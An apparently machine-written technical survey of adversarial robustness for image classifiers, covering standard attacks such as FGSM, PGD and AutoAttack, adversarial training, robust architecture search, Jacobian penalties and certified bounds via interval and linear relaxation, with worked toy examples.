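# Jacobian Penalties and Certified Bounds as Objectives for Robust Neural Networks

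## Robustness, attacks and architecture search: the concepts needed

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to classify an input correctly after someone has altered it slightly to cause a mistake. Most networks lack this ability, and an image classifier that gets nearly every ordinary photograph right can fail on almost all of the same photographs after a change that no person would notice. Two of the many proposed remedies add a term to the objective, the quantity that an optimiser minimises while it builds the network. A Jacobian penalty measures how sharply the network's outputs respond to its inputs, and takes little computation. A certified bound is a proven limit on how badly the network can do within a set of allowed changes, and usually takes more computation. Either term can guide both the training of a network's weights and an automated search for its architecture,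 the layout of operations to which those weights belong.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

A classifier takes an image, which is a list of numbers, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define adversarial examples for an image x that the classifier classifies correctly, given a distance measure and a perturbation budget ε. The threat model is the set of all valid images within distance ε of x. An adversarial example is any image in that set that the classifier puts in a wrong class.

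The change to an image, δ, has one entry per pixel value, and its size is usually measured by one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry of δ, ignoring sign. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker alter every pixel at once as long as no pixel value changes too much, while an ℓ2 limit restricts the overall size of the change but lets the attacker concentrate it in one place.

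Digital images usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The common budget ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm allows each red, green or blue value to move by up to 8 of those steps, about 3% of the range. Robustness in one norm need not carry over to another, because each budget can allow changes that the other forbids. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, over three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Croce and Hein used on the same images. Yet that ℓ2 budget lets a single value move by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

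The damage done by such small changes is easiest to understand in a linear model. Suppose the model's score is the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. The change in score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because their designers make them nearly linear so that they train easily. They tested logistic regression, a linear two-class model, on telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is far larger than 8/255, but people can still read the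 altered digits.

### The worst loss, and three ways to approach it

The raw class scores are the logits, written $z_1, \dots, z_K$. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class y. For robustness the more telling quantity is the margin, the true class's logit minus its strongest rival:

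$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x)$$

The prediction is right when the margin is positive. An attacker succeeds by pushing it below zero without exceeding the budget.

Ordinary training chooses weights θ that make the average loss small on the training images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined robust training by letting the attacker move first:

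$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss that any allowed change can cause, and the outer minimum is the lowest average of this worst loss that any choice of weights can achieve. If the worst loss at an image is low enough, no allowed attack works on that image, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

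Nobody can compute the inner maximum at the scale training needs. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, point out that computing it means finding the global maximum of a function with many separate peaks, and that the exact problem is NP-complete for piecewise-linear networks, which include most image classifiers. Every practical method therefore uses a substitute for the inner maximum.

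An attack searches for a change to the input, within a fixed budget, that raises the loss. The loss it reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the input it finds is within the budget. A failed attack can mean either that no adversarial example exists within the budget or that the search was too weak to find one.

A sound certificate approaches from the other side. By following whole ranges of inputs through the network, a verifier computes a figure that the true class's lead over each rival provably never drops below, anywhere in the allowed set. Feeding these pessimistic leads into the loss gives an upper bound on the worst loss, and if all of them are positive the prediction is proved safe. A certificate can fail too, on an image that is in fact safe, because the pessimism was excessive. De Palma and colleagues' framework comes down to one line:

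$$\text{loss under an attack} \;\le\; \text{worst loss} \;\le\; \text{loss from a certificate}$$

The Jacobian has no fixed place in that line. It is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input values, so it describes how the outputs would change if the network were exactly linear around x. Real networks are not linear, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose a margin depends on one input, which can change by an amount t of at most 0.03. If the margin is 1 − 100·max(0, t − 0.01), its slope at t = 0 is zero, so the linear estimate stays at 1, yet at t = 0.03 the true margin is −1 and the prediction is wrong. If the margin is 1 − 100·min(t, 0.005), the slope at t = 0 is −100 and the linear estimate falls to −2, but the true margin never falls below 0.5. *DSRNA* (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2020) calls its Jacobian measure a "Jacobian norm bound". The inequality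 in its derivation is valid, but the paper applies it after replacing the network with its linear approximation, so it bounds the approximation rather than the network.

Whether a bound is called "upper" or "lower" depends on the quantity being bounded. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness, and Hosseini and colleagues call their certificate a "certified lower bound". Both phrases are consistent with the line above because they refer to the size of change a network withstands, which falls as the worst loss rises.

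### Four attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

On logistic regression this is exactly the most damaging ℓ∞ change. On a deep network it is a quick first guess.

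Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually starting from a random point within the budget. It recomputes the gradient at each step and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

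Carlini and Wagner instead searched for the smallest input change δ that causes a misclassification. Their attack minimises the size of δ plus a constant c times a term that reaches zero once the network predicts a chosen wrong class, and it tunes c by repeated trials. This attack is targeted, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class.

AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for a minimal change. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help.

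Square Attack, the gradient-free member of AutoAttack, guards against gradient masking, where a network's gradients become uninformative although adversarial examples still exist. Scaling alone can cause masking. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant leaves every prediction unchanged, but the probability of the true class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, so a PGD attack on that loss has no usable gradient. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with this problem that had 81.3% accuracy on clean images and 79.7% under their PGD variant with cross-entropy. The full ensemble reduced its accuracy to 40.2%. On another defence, for which the original paper had reported 52.4%, accuracy was at least 32.3% under the gradient-based attacks but 20.4% under Square Attack alone. Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original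 papers had reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. A reported accuracy under attack therefore applies only to the attack and budget used to measure it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses an attack to approximate the inner maximum. For each batch of training images, it runs the attack against the current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per update with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, which makes training take several times as much computation. Their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The same network's accuracy fell as the attack got stronger, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Croce and Hein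 later ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model from the same work and measured 44.0% accuracy, which suggests that twenty-step PGD had already come fairly close to the worst case there.

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training against a weak attack can reduce that bound while leaving the worst-case loss high. De Palma and colleagues describe one such failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on FGSM examples stays accurate under FGSM while its accuracy under PGD falls to about zero. Certified training cannot fail in this way because it minimises an upper bound, though it can constrain the network so much that clean accuracy suffers. A Jacobian penalty lacks this protection, since a low value at the training images does not determine how the network behaves a short distance away.

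### Differentiable architecture search

All of this assumes a fixed architecture. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) uses gradient descent to adjust the architecture itself. Its search took a few GPU-days, while earlier automated searches, which trained and scored large numbers of separate designs, took 2,000 GPU-days in one case and 3,150 in another.

The method designs a cell, a small module that repeats throughout the network. A cell consists of nodes, which hold intermediate results, and connections between them, each of which needs an operation. DARTS offers eight candidates for image networks: four kinds of convolution (learned local filters), two kinds of pooling (which take the maximum or average of neighbouring values), an identity that passes its input through, and a "zero" that removes the connection. The search does not pick one at the outset. It runs all the candidates on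 every connection and mixes their outputs:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})} \, o(x)$$

The numbers α are the architecture variables. Raising one of them gives its operation a larger share of the mix. The mix changes smoothly with α, so the loss has a gradient with respect to α, as it does for any weight.

This gives two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem finds the weights w that minimise the loss on training images for a given α. The outer problem finds the α that minimises the loss on separate validation images, given those weights. Solving the inner problem in full for every change of α would be too slow, so DARTS approximates the solution with a single gradient step on the weights and alternates between updating w and updating α. When the search ends, DARTS keeps each node's two strongest incoming operations, excluding "zero", and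 removes the rest. Liu and colleagues then discarded the weights from the search, stacked copies of the chosen cell into a larger network, and trained it from random starting weights.

Hosseini and colleagues kept this structure and added a robustness measure R, either a certified bound or a Jacobian measure, to the outer problem only:

$$\min_\alpha \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) - \gamma R(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$$

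Here γ sets how much robustness matters relative to accuracy. R does not appear in the inner problem, so it influences which operations are kept but does not train the weights. It also depends on the search weights, which are discarded before the final network is trained. A bound proved during the search therefore does not apply to the final network, which needs its own certificate after retraining. When the same bound or penalty is used as a training loss, it acts directly on the deployed weights. Success in one role is weak evidence for success in the other, because selection helps only if some of an architecture's robustness remains after it is retrained from scratch.

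There is decent evidence that some architectures are more robust than others. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 distinct networks in a standard search space, all trained with the same ordinary recipe. Among networks with equal numbers of parameters, mean accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%. These means include attack budgets as small as 0.1/255, so they are weak evidence of accuracy at 8/255, but they do show that robustness varies enough for an architecture search to select for it.

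A search can also combine architecture selection with robust training. In *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures*, Ou, Xie and colleagues (2022) used an adversarial loss in both the inner and the outer problem, and wrote that architecture design is not meant to replace adversarial training. They regard certified bounds and Jacobian norms as indirect proxies, and prefer to select on the loss under attack because it measures prediction directly. That loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a search that relies on it inherits the weaknesses of the attack it uses.

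## Theory of the Jacobian penalty: what it controls and what it costs

A Jacobian penalty treats the network as linear around each training image, because there is a simple formula for the worst change that an allowed perturbation can cause in a linear function's output. The penalty adds that formula, or something close to it, to the objective.

### From a Taylor expansion to a norm

Let J be the Jacobian at an image x with n input values, and let $J_k$ be its row for the logit $z_k$. For a small change δ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

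$$z_k(x+\delta) \approx z_k(x) + J_k \cdot \delta$$

An attacker with a budget ε in the ℓp norm wants $J_k \cdot \delta$ to be as large as possible. Hölder's inequality limits it:

$$|J_k \cdot \delta| \;\le\; \|J_k\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p \;\le\; \varepsilon \, \|J_k\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm, so it is ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute derivatives in the row) for an ℓ∞ attack and ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attack. For a single logit, the attacker can reach the limit exactly by moving every input by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign (ℓ∞) or by moving along the row (ℓ2). The εmn damage to the linear model in the previous section is the ℓ∞ case, since mn, the average absolute weight times the number of inputs, is the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

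The choice of norm makes a large difference on images. A Jacobian row with 3,072 entries of 0.01, the size of a CIFAR-10 input, has the same ℓ2 norm (0.554) as a row with a single entry of 0.554 and zeros elsewhere. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the first row's logit can move by 0.96 and the second's by only 0.017.

Hosseini and colleagues apply these steps to every logit and average over the K classes, so their measure grows with the sum of the row norms. For ℓ2 attacks they equate the sum of the rows' ℓ2 norms with the Frobenius norm, which is a mistake. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the two quantities only bound each other:

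$$\|J\|_F \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|J_k\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{K}\, \|J\|_F$$

For a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), the sum of the row norms is 7 and the Frobenius norm is 5. With ten classes, the sum can be as much as 3.16 times the Frobenius norm. The two measures can also rank networks differently, which matters if a search uses them to choose between designs. For example, a two-class network with row norms 5 and 0 has a smaller sum than one with row norms 3.4 and 3.4 (5 against 6.8) but a larger Frobenius norm (5 against 4.8).

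### The random-projection estimate and its cost

The squared Frobenius norm has a practical advantage over the other candidates, in that a single backward pass can estimate it. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, built their training objective on it:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = L + \frac{\lambda}{2} \cdot \text{average of } \|J(x)\|_F^2 \text{ over the batch}$$

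A backward pass computes the derivatives of one number with respect to all the inputs, so computing the exact Jacobian takes K passes, one for each logit. Hoffman and colleagues attribute this method to *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) and point out that the overhead would be prohibitive on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes.

Their alternative is to mix the logits at random before differentiating. For each image the algorithm draws K numbers from a normal distribution and divides them by their joint length, which gives a random unit vector v. It then forms the single number v·z and differentiates that with respect to the image. The result is the vector vJ, and its squared length satisfies

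$$\|J\|_F^2 = K \; \mathbb{E}_v\left[ \|vJ\|_2^2 \right]$$

The factor K is needed because the squared entries of a unit vector sum to 1, so each averages 1/K, while products of different entries average zero. With the rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) again, the squared length of vJ is $9v_1^2 + 16v_2^2$, which averages 12.5. Doubling that gives 25, the squared norm of J. A single draw, after doubling, can give anything from 18 to 32.

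Hoffman and colleagues' formula for the estimate from a finite number of draws omits a factor of C, the number of classes, though the exact identity before it and the pseudocode after it both include it. Implementing the formula as printed makes the penalty 10 times too weak on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times too weak on ImageNet, unless λ is raised to compensate. The factor disappears if each entry of v has variance 1. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) uses this version of the method for networks that simulate systems changing over time.

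One draw gives a noisy estimate. Hoffman and colleagues prove that its variance, relative to the square of the true value, is at most 2(K − 1)/(K + 2). For ten classes this bound is 1.5, so the typical error can exceed the true value. The noise is greatest when all the rows point along the same line, and it vanishes when they are perpendicular and equally long. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of random directions averaged, and *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) still relies on this property. Errors on different images in a batch also partly cancel. If these errors are independent, a batch of 100 reduces the worst-case error to about 12%. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Hoffman and colleagues trained with one draw, with three, and with the exact norm, and found almost no difference in test accuracy or in the final Jacobian norm.

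With one draw, training took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small convolutional network on MNIST. The largest observed increase was a factor of about 2, for ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network) on CIFAR-10. The penalty adds more work than one backward pass because it is made of derivatives, which the optimiser must differentiate again with respect to the weights. This is still much less computation than adversarial training with seven PGD steps, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass.

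Other norms take more computation to estimate than the Frobenius norm. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, estimate that multiplying the Jacobian by one vector takes roughly as much computation as one backward pass. In their experiments, the Frobenius norm took one such product, and the spectral norm, the largest factor by which J can stretch an ℓ2 change, took three in sequence. Their own penalty, which targets the input value with the most influence on the logits as a group, took five. They also found that applying it only once every 50 training steps made the added time negligible and kept its advantage in clean accuracy.

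The random-projection estimate does not suit every threat equally well. For n inputs and K classes, the sum of all absolute entries of J, which the ℓ∞ derivation uses, can exceed the Frobenius norm by a factor of up to √(nK), or 175 on CIFAR-10. Hosseini and colleagues report using random projection in their search, but a single projection gives neither of the row-norm sums they derived.

### Why the margin has to come into it

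Robustness depends on how far an image is from the decision boundary, and a small Jacobian alone does not determine that distance. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) calls that distance the input margin, to keep it apart from the margin between logits. A first-order estimate of the ℓ2 distance divides the lead over each rival by the steepness of that lead, and takes the smallest result. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, connected this estimate to the Frobenius norm:

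$$\min_{i \neq y} \frac{z_y - z_i}{\|J_y - J_i\|_2} \;\ge\; \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\, \|J\|_F}$$

The √2 appears because the squared length of the difference between two rows is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths. The spectral norm can replace the Frobenius norm in this inequality, which makes it tighter because the spectral norm is never larger. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the step that justifies this replacement in the proof of its own bound.

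Dividing every logit by 10 reduces the Jacobian norm to a tenth and the squared penalty to a hundredth, but the network is just as easy to fool. The margin also falls to a tenth, so the ratio of margin to Jacobian norm stays the same, as do all the predictions and adversarial examples.

During training, the cross-entropy loss partly prevents this. In a two-class network with a margin of 5, the division raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.47. A joint objective therefore indirectly favors a good ratio, with λ setting the balance between the loss and the penalty. Comparing trained networks by their Jacobian norms alone has no such safeguard. Hoffman and colleagues report that on MNIST their penalty cut the norm from 32.9 to 1.1 with no loss of accuracy, and they take this as a sign that the distances to the boundary had grown. The smaller norm alone does not establish that, although their attack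 results, covered with the other training experiments, also suggest it.

The Frobenius norm also charges for slopes that do no harm. If all the logits rise together when a pixel brightens, every row of J has a large entry there, yet no margin moves. A penalty on the differences between rows, known as cross-Lipschitz regularisation, avoids this. The relation between the two is

$$\sum_{i<j} \|J_i - J_j\|_2^2 = K\,\|J\|_F^2 - \Big\| \sum_k J_k \Big\|_2^2$$

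and the subtracted term is the common movement. It is unclear that the distinction matters much in practice, since a network can lower the Frobenius penalty by removing the common movement without touching its predictions.

The input-gradient penalty has a different problem with scale. By the chain rule, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is the sum of the Jacobian's rows, each weighted by the error in the corresponding predicted probability. One ordinary backward pass computes it exactly, with no random vectors. Once a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.99, both weights have magnitude 0.01, and the penalty nearly disappears however steep the logits are. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024) gives this as the main difference between the two methods.

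### Wu and Li's bound on the adversarial loss

Wu and Li also set out to connect the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training, by showing that a loss with the penalty added is an approximate upper bound on the worst loss within the budget. They assume that the loss is Lipschitz in the logits, meaning that it changes by at most a constant Λ times any change in them. For cross-entropy this holds with $\Lambda_2 = \sqrt{2}$ when ℓ2 length measures the change in the logits, and with $\Lambda_1 = 1$ when the ℓ1 norm does. They then replace the loss at the worst point by its first-order expansion around x. For an ℓ2 attack the rest is a chain of inequalities:

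$$L + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta \;\le\; L + \varepsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_2 \;\le\; L + \varepsilon \Lambda_2 \|J\|_F \;\le\; L + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \Lambda_2^2 \|J\|_F^2$$

The first step applies Hölder's inequality with p = 2, and the second uses the chain rule and the Lipschitz assumption. The third uses $x \le (1 + x^2)/2$ to bound the norm in terms of the squared norm, which Hoffman and colleagues' method can estimate. For an ℓ∞ attack the corresponding result is $L + \varepsilon \Lambda_1 \|J\|_{1,1}$, where $\|J\|_{1,1}$ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of $J$. This agrees with the dual norms above.

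The word "approximate" refers to two gaps. First, the first-order expansion can underestimate the loss at the worst point by any amount. Second, Wu and Li multiply the penalty by a factor λ because the bound itself may regularise too strongly. In their MNIST experiment, for example, the squared Frobenius norm of the unpenalised network was 1,280, so at their ℓ2 budget of 0.5 the last term of the bound is 640, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Their penalised runs at that budget used λ of 0.02 and 0.2. When λ is below 1, the training objective can fall below even the linearised worst loss.

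Wu and Li therefore trained a five-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images and measured its loss under a 20-step PGD attack. For the setting they plotted, this loss stayed below the penalised loss throughout training, and the two fell together. That is encouraging, but the loss under an attack cannot confirm an upper bound on the worst loss. In the ℓ2 experiment, the stronger penalty reduced the squared norm to 3.1 and raised test accuracy under attack from 69.2% to 87.6%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 89.5% to 93.6%, which is plausible because almost any sensible constraint reduces overfitting with so few training images.

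A second group of theorems in the same paper concerns generalisation, or whether a low penalised loss on the training images implies a low one on new images. The bound on the gap between these losses shrinks as the Jacobian norms shrink, which supports the method qualitatively. However, the bound is too large to be a useful guarantee here. It contains the factor 12√(P/N) for P weights and N training images, which alone is about 125 for the experiment's roughly 109,000 weights and 1,000 images. The theorems also concern the penalised loss and not the true worst loss, so the error from the first-order expansion remains.

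### Network A: a zero Jacobian with an adversarial example nearby

A small example shows how wide that gap can be. Network A has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two classes. Its margin is

$$m(x) = 1 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

where ReLU, the most common nonlinear unit in image networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The two logits are m/2 and −m/2. At the point (0.4, 0.4) the inputs sum to 0.8, so the ReLU returns zero, the margin is 1 and the prediction is right. The ReLU also stays at zero for every small change to the inputs, so both rows of the Jacobian are zero. The Frobenius penalty is zero, as is every other norm of J, and the first-order distance to the boundary is infinite.

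The prediction flips once the ReLU exceeds 0.25, which happens when the inputs sum to more than 1.25. Raising both inputs by a little over 0.225 is enough. At (0.63, 0.63), for instance, the margin is −0.04. The true ℓ∞ radius of Network A at the original input is 0.225, and the true ℓ2 radius is 0.45/√2, or about 0.318.

Gradient-based attacks often fail here for the same reason. FGSM computes a gradient of zero and leaves the input unchanged. PGD with a budget of 0.23 and a uniformly random starting point succeeds only if it starts where the ReLU is active. This happens about 16% of the time, so a few restarts would find the adversarial example. Network A, which has the best possible Jacobian score, is a small example of gradient masking.

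Trained networks show a milder form of the same thing. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on MNIST images before and after DeepFool, an attack that steps repeatedly towards the nearest boundary of the linearised network. Without a defence, the norm rose from 0.140 on the original images to 0.188 on the altered ones. With adversarial training, it rose only from 0.141 to 0.143, so the two networks' norms differed noticeably only on the altered images. With the Jacobian penalty, the norm was much lower on both sets of images but still rose by about 72%, from 0.032 to 0.055.

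One way to rule out a case like Network A is to limit the Jacobian everywhere within the budget, not just at x. Sokolić and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for ℓ2 changes, which divides the margin by the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian in the surrounding ball. Their printed constant is too large by a factor of 2, because it multiplies the margin by √2 instead of dividing it by √2. In Network A the spectral norm reaches 4 once the ReLU is active, so the printed version gives a radius of 0.354, which exceeds the true radius of 0.318. The corrected version gives 0.177, which is valid. For ℓ∞ changes, the largest ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient is 8, which guarantees a radius of 1/8, or 0.125, a little over half the true one.

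The other way is to limit how fast the slope can change. Suppose a constant κ exists such that moving the input by a distance r changes the margin's gradient by at most κr, measured in the dual norm. If the gradient at x has dual norm g, the margin after any change of size r is at least m − gr − κr²/2. Setting that to zero gives a certified radius, which Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derived for any ℓp norm:

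$$r = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2\kappa m}}{\kappa}$$

With more than two classes, the radius is the smallest such value over all rival classes. When g is zero, the radius is √(2m/κ). A network with Network A's margin of 1 and zero gradient can therefore have an adversarial example at distance 0.225 only if κ is at least 39.5.

Network A has no finite κ because its gradient jumps from zero to (−4, −4) at the kink in the ReLU. The theorem requires a continuously differentiable network, which excludes ReLU networks. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth curve, softplus with sharpness 20, leaves Network A's true ℓ∞ radius at 0.225 to three decimal places. Now κ is 80, g is 0.14, and the formula certifies a radius of 0.156. Doubling the sharpness would double κ and reduce the certified radius to about 0.11, although the true radius would hardly change. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial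 Attacks* (2020) had earlier used numerical optimisation to obtain ℓ2 certificates from limits on curvature. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) similarly found, but without a guarantee, that in a second-order approximation robustness falls as either the gradient or the curvature grows.

ReLU networks need a different measure of smoothness. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses the largest gap within the budget between the loss and its linear approximation at x. The gap can be defined the same way for the margin, and if m − εg exceeds the largest such gap, no change within the budget can flip the prediction. For Network A at a budget of 0.23, the gap is 1.04, slightly more than the margin of 1, so the test correctly does not certify the prediction. But finding the largest gap is as hard as finding the worst loss, so a guarantee needs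 an upper bound on the gap, the curvature or the slope that holds throughout the set of allowed changes.

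## Theory of certified bounds: what they guarantee and what they cost

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least computation of any method for computing a certified bound. It computes lower and upper bounds on every value each unit can output within the budget. IBP uses no derivatives, so a flat spot like the one in Network A cannot invalidate its bounds.

### Interval bounds and the loss they give

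At an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the interval for input i runs from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store the intervals of each layer as a vector of centres μ and a vector of half-widths r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b changes them to

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r$$

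where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values allow for the worst case, in which every incoming value sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the result furthest. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so its output interval runs from ReLU(μ′ − r′) to ReLU(μ′ + r′). Convolutions are linear and follow the same rule as other linear layers. For an ℓ2 budget only the first layer changes: each half-width there is ε times the ℓ2 length of the unit's row of weights, by Hölder's inequality.

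Bounding each logit separately in the last layer can understate the true class's lead. Suppose the true class's logit is $z_1 = h + 0.5$ and a rival's is $z_2 = h$, where $h$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Their separate intervals are 0.5 to 1.5 and 0 to 1, which would allow $z_1$ to trail by 0.5, although it always leads by exactly 0.5. Gowal and colleagues therefore subtract each rival's row of the last weight matrix from the true class's row before computing the bound. This gives a lower bound $\underline{m}_i$ on the true class's lead over each rival $i$.

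These lower bounds turn into an upper bound on the loss because cross-entropy depends only on the leads, and rises whenever one of them shrinks:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big)$$

An optimiser can differentiate the right-hand side with respect to the weights and minimise it like any other loss.

Network A has the margin 1 − 4 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and, at the point (0.4, 0.4), a true ℓ∞ radius of 0.225. The input to its ReLU lies between −0.2 − 2ε and −0.2 + 2ε. Once ε exceeds 0.1, the ReLU can output as much as 2ε − 0.2, and the margin is at least

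$$1 - 4(2\varepsilon - 0.2) = 1.8 - 8\varepsilon$$

This reaches zero at ε = 0.225, which is the true radius. IBP is exact here because Network A has only one hidden unit.

Network B has two. Its margin is

$$m(x) = 0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$$

The added ReLU is never smaller than the subtracted one, so the margin never falls below 0.5 and no input of any size flips the prediction. At the origin, $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −2ε and 2ε. IBP gives the added unit a lowest value of 2 − 2ε and the subtracted unit a highest value of 1 + 2ε, and combines the two:

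$$0.5 + (2 - 2\varepsilon) - (1 + 2\varepsilon) = 1.5 - 4\varepsilon$$

IBP therefore certifies only radii below 0.375. Its bound combines the lowest value of the added unit, which occurs when $x_1 - x_2 = -2\varepsilon$, with the highest value of the subtracted unit, which occurs when $x_1 - x_2 = 2\varepsilon$. No input produces both, but IBP combines them because it keeps each unit's range and not how the units vary together. This also inflates the training loss. At ε = 0.3 the IBP loss for Network B is 0.554, while the worst loss that any allowed change can cause is 0.201.

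### Linear relaxation and backward composition

Linear relaxation keeps track of how units depend on the input, at the price of more computation. It starts from an interval [l, u] for the input z of each ReLU. If l is positive, the ReLU is active throughout and simply outputs z. If u is negative, it always outputs zero. Both cases are exactly linear. The ReLU is unstable when l < 0 < u, and the relaxation then encloses it between two lines:

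$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval [l, u]. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, sets α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines.

CROWN then works backwards from the output, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. The margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer. Wherever a unit has a positive coefficient in that function, CROWN substitutes the unit's lower line, and wherever the coefficient is negative it substitutes the upper line. The result is a linear function of the layer before, and the procedure repeats until only the network's inputs remain. At that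 point there is a row of coefficients a and a constant c such that

$$m(x + \delta) \;\ge\; a \cdot (x+\delta) + c \;\ge\; a \cdot x + c - \varepsilon \|a\|_q$$

for every δ within the budget. The last step is Hölder's inequality with the same dual norm as in the theory of the Jacobian penalty. The row a takes the place of the margin's gradient, but this inequality holds throughout the allowed set. *CNN-Cert* (2019) applies the same approach to convolutional networks.

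In Network B, both units stay active around the origin while ε is below 0.5. Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU by its input, so the margin becomes 0.5 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 1.5. The inputs cancel, so a is zero and the bound is exact. Above 0.5, the subtracted unit becomes unstable and CROWN's lower bound becomes 2.5 − 2ε, which equals the true minimum up to ε = 1. Beyond that, the added unit is also unstable, and the bound keeps falling while the true minimum stays at 0.5. CROWN certifies robustness for ε below 1.25, over three times IBP's limit.

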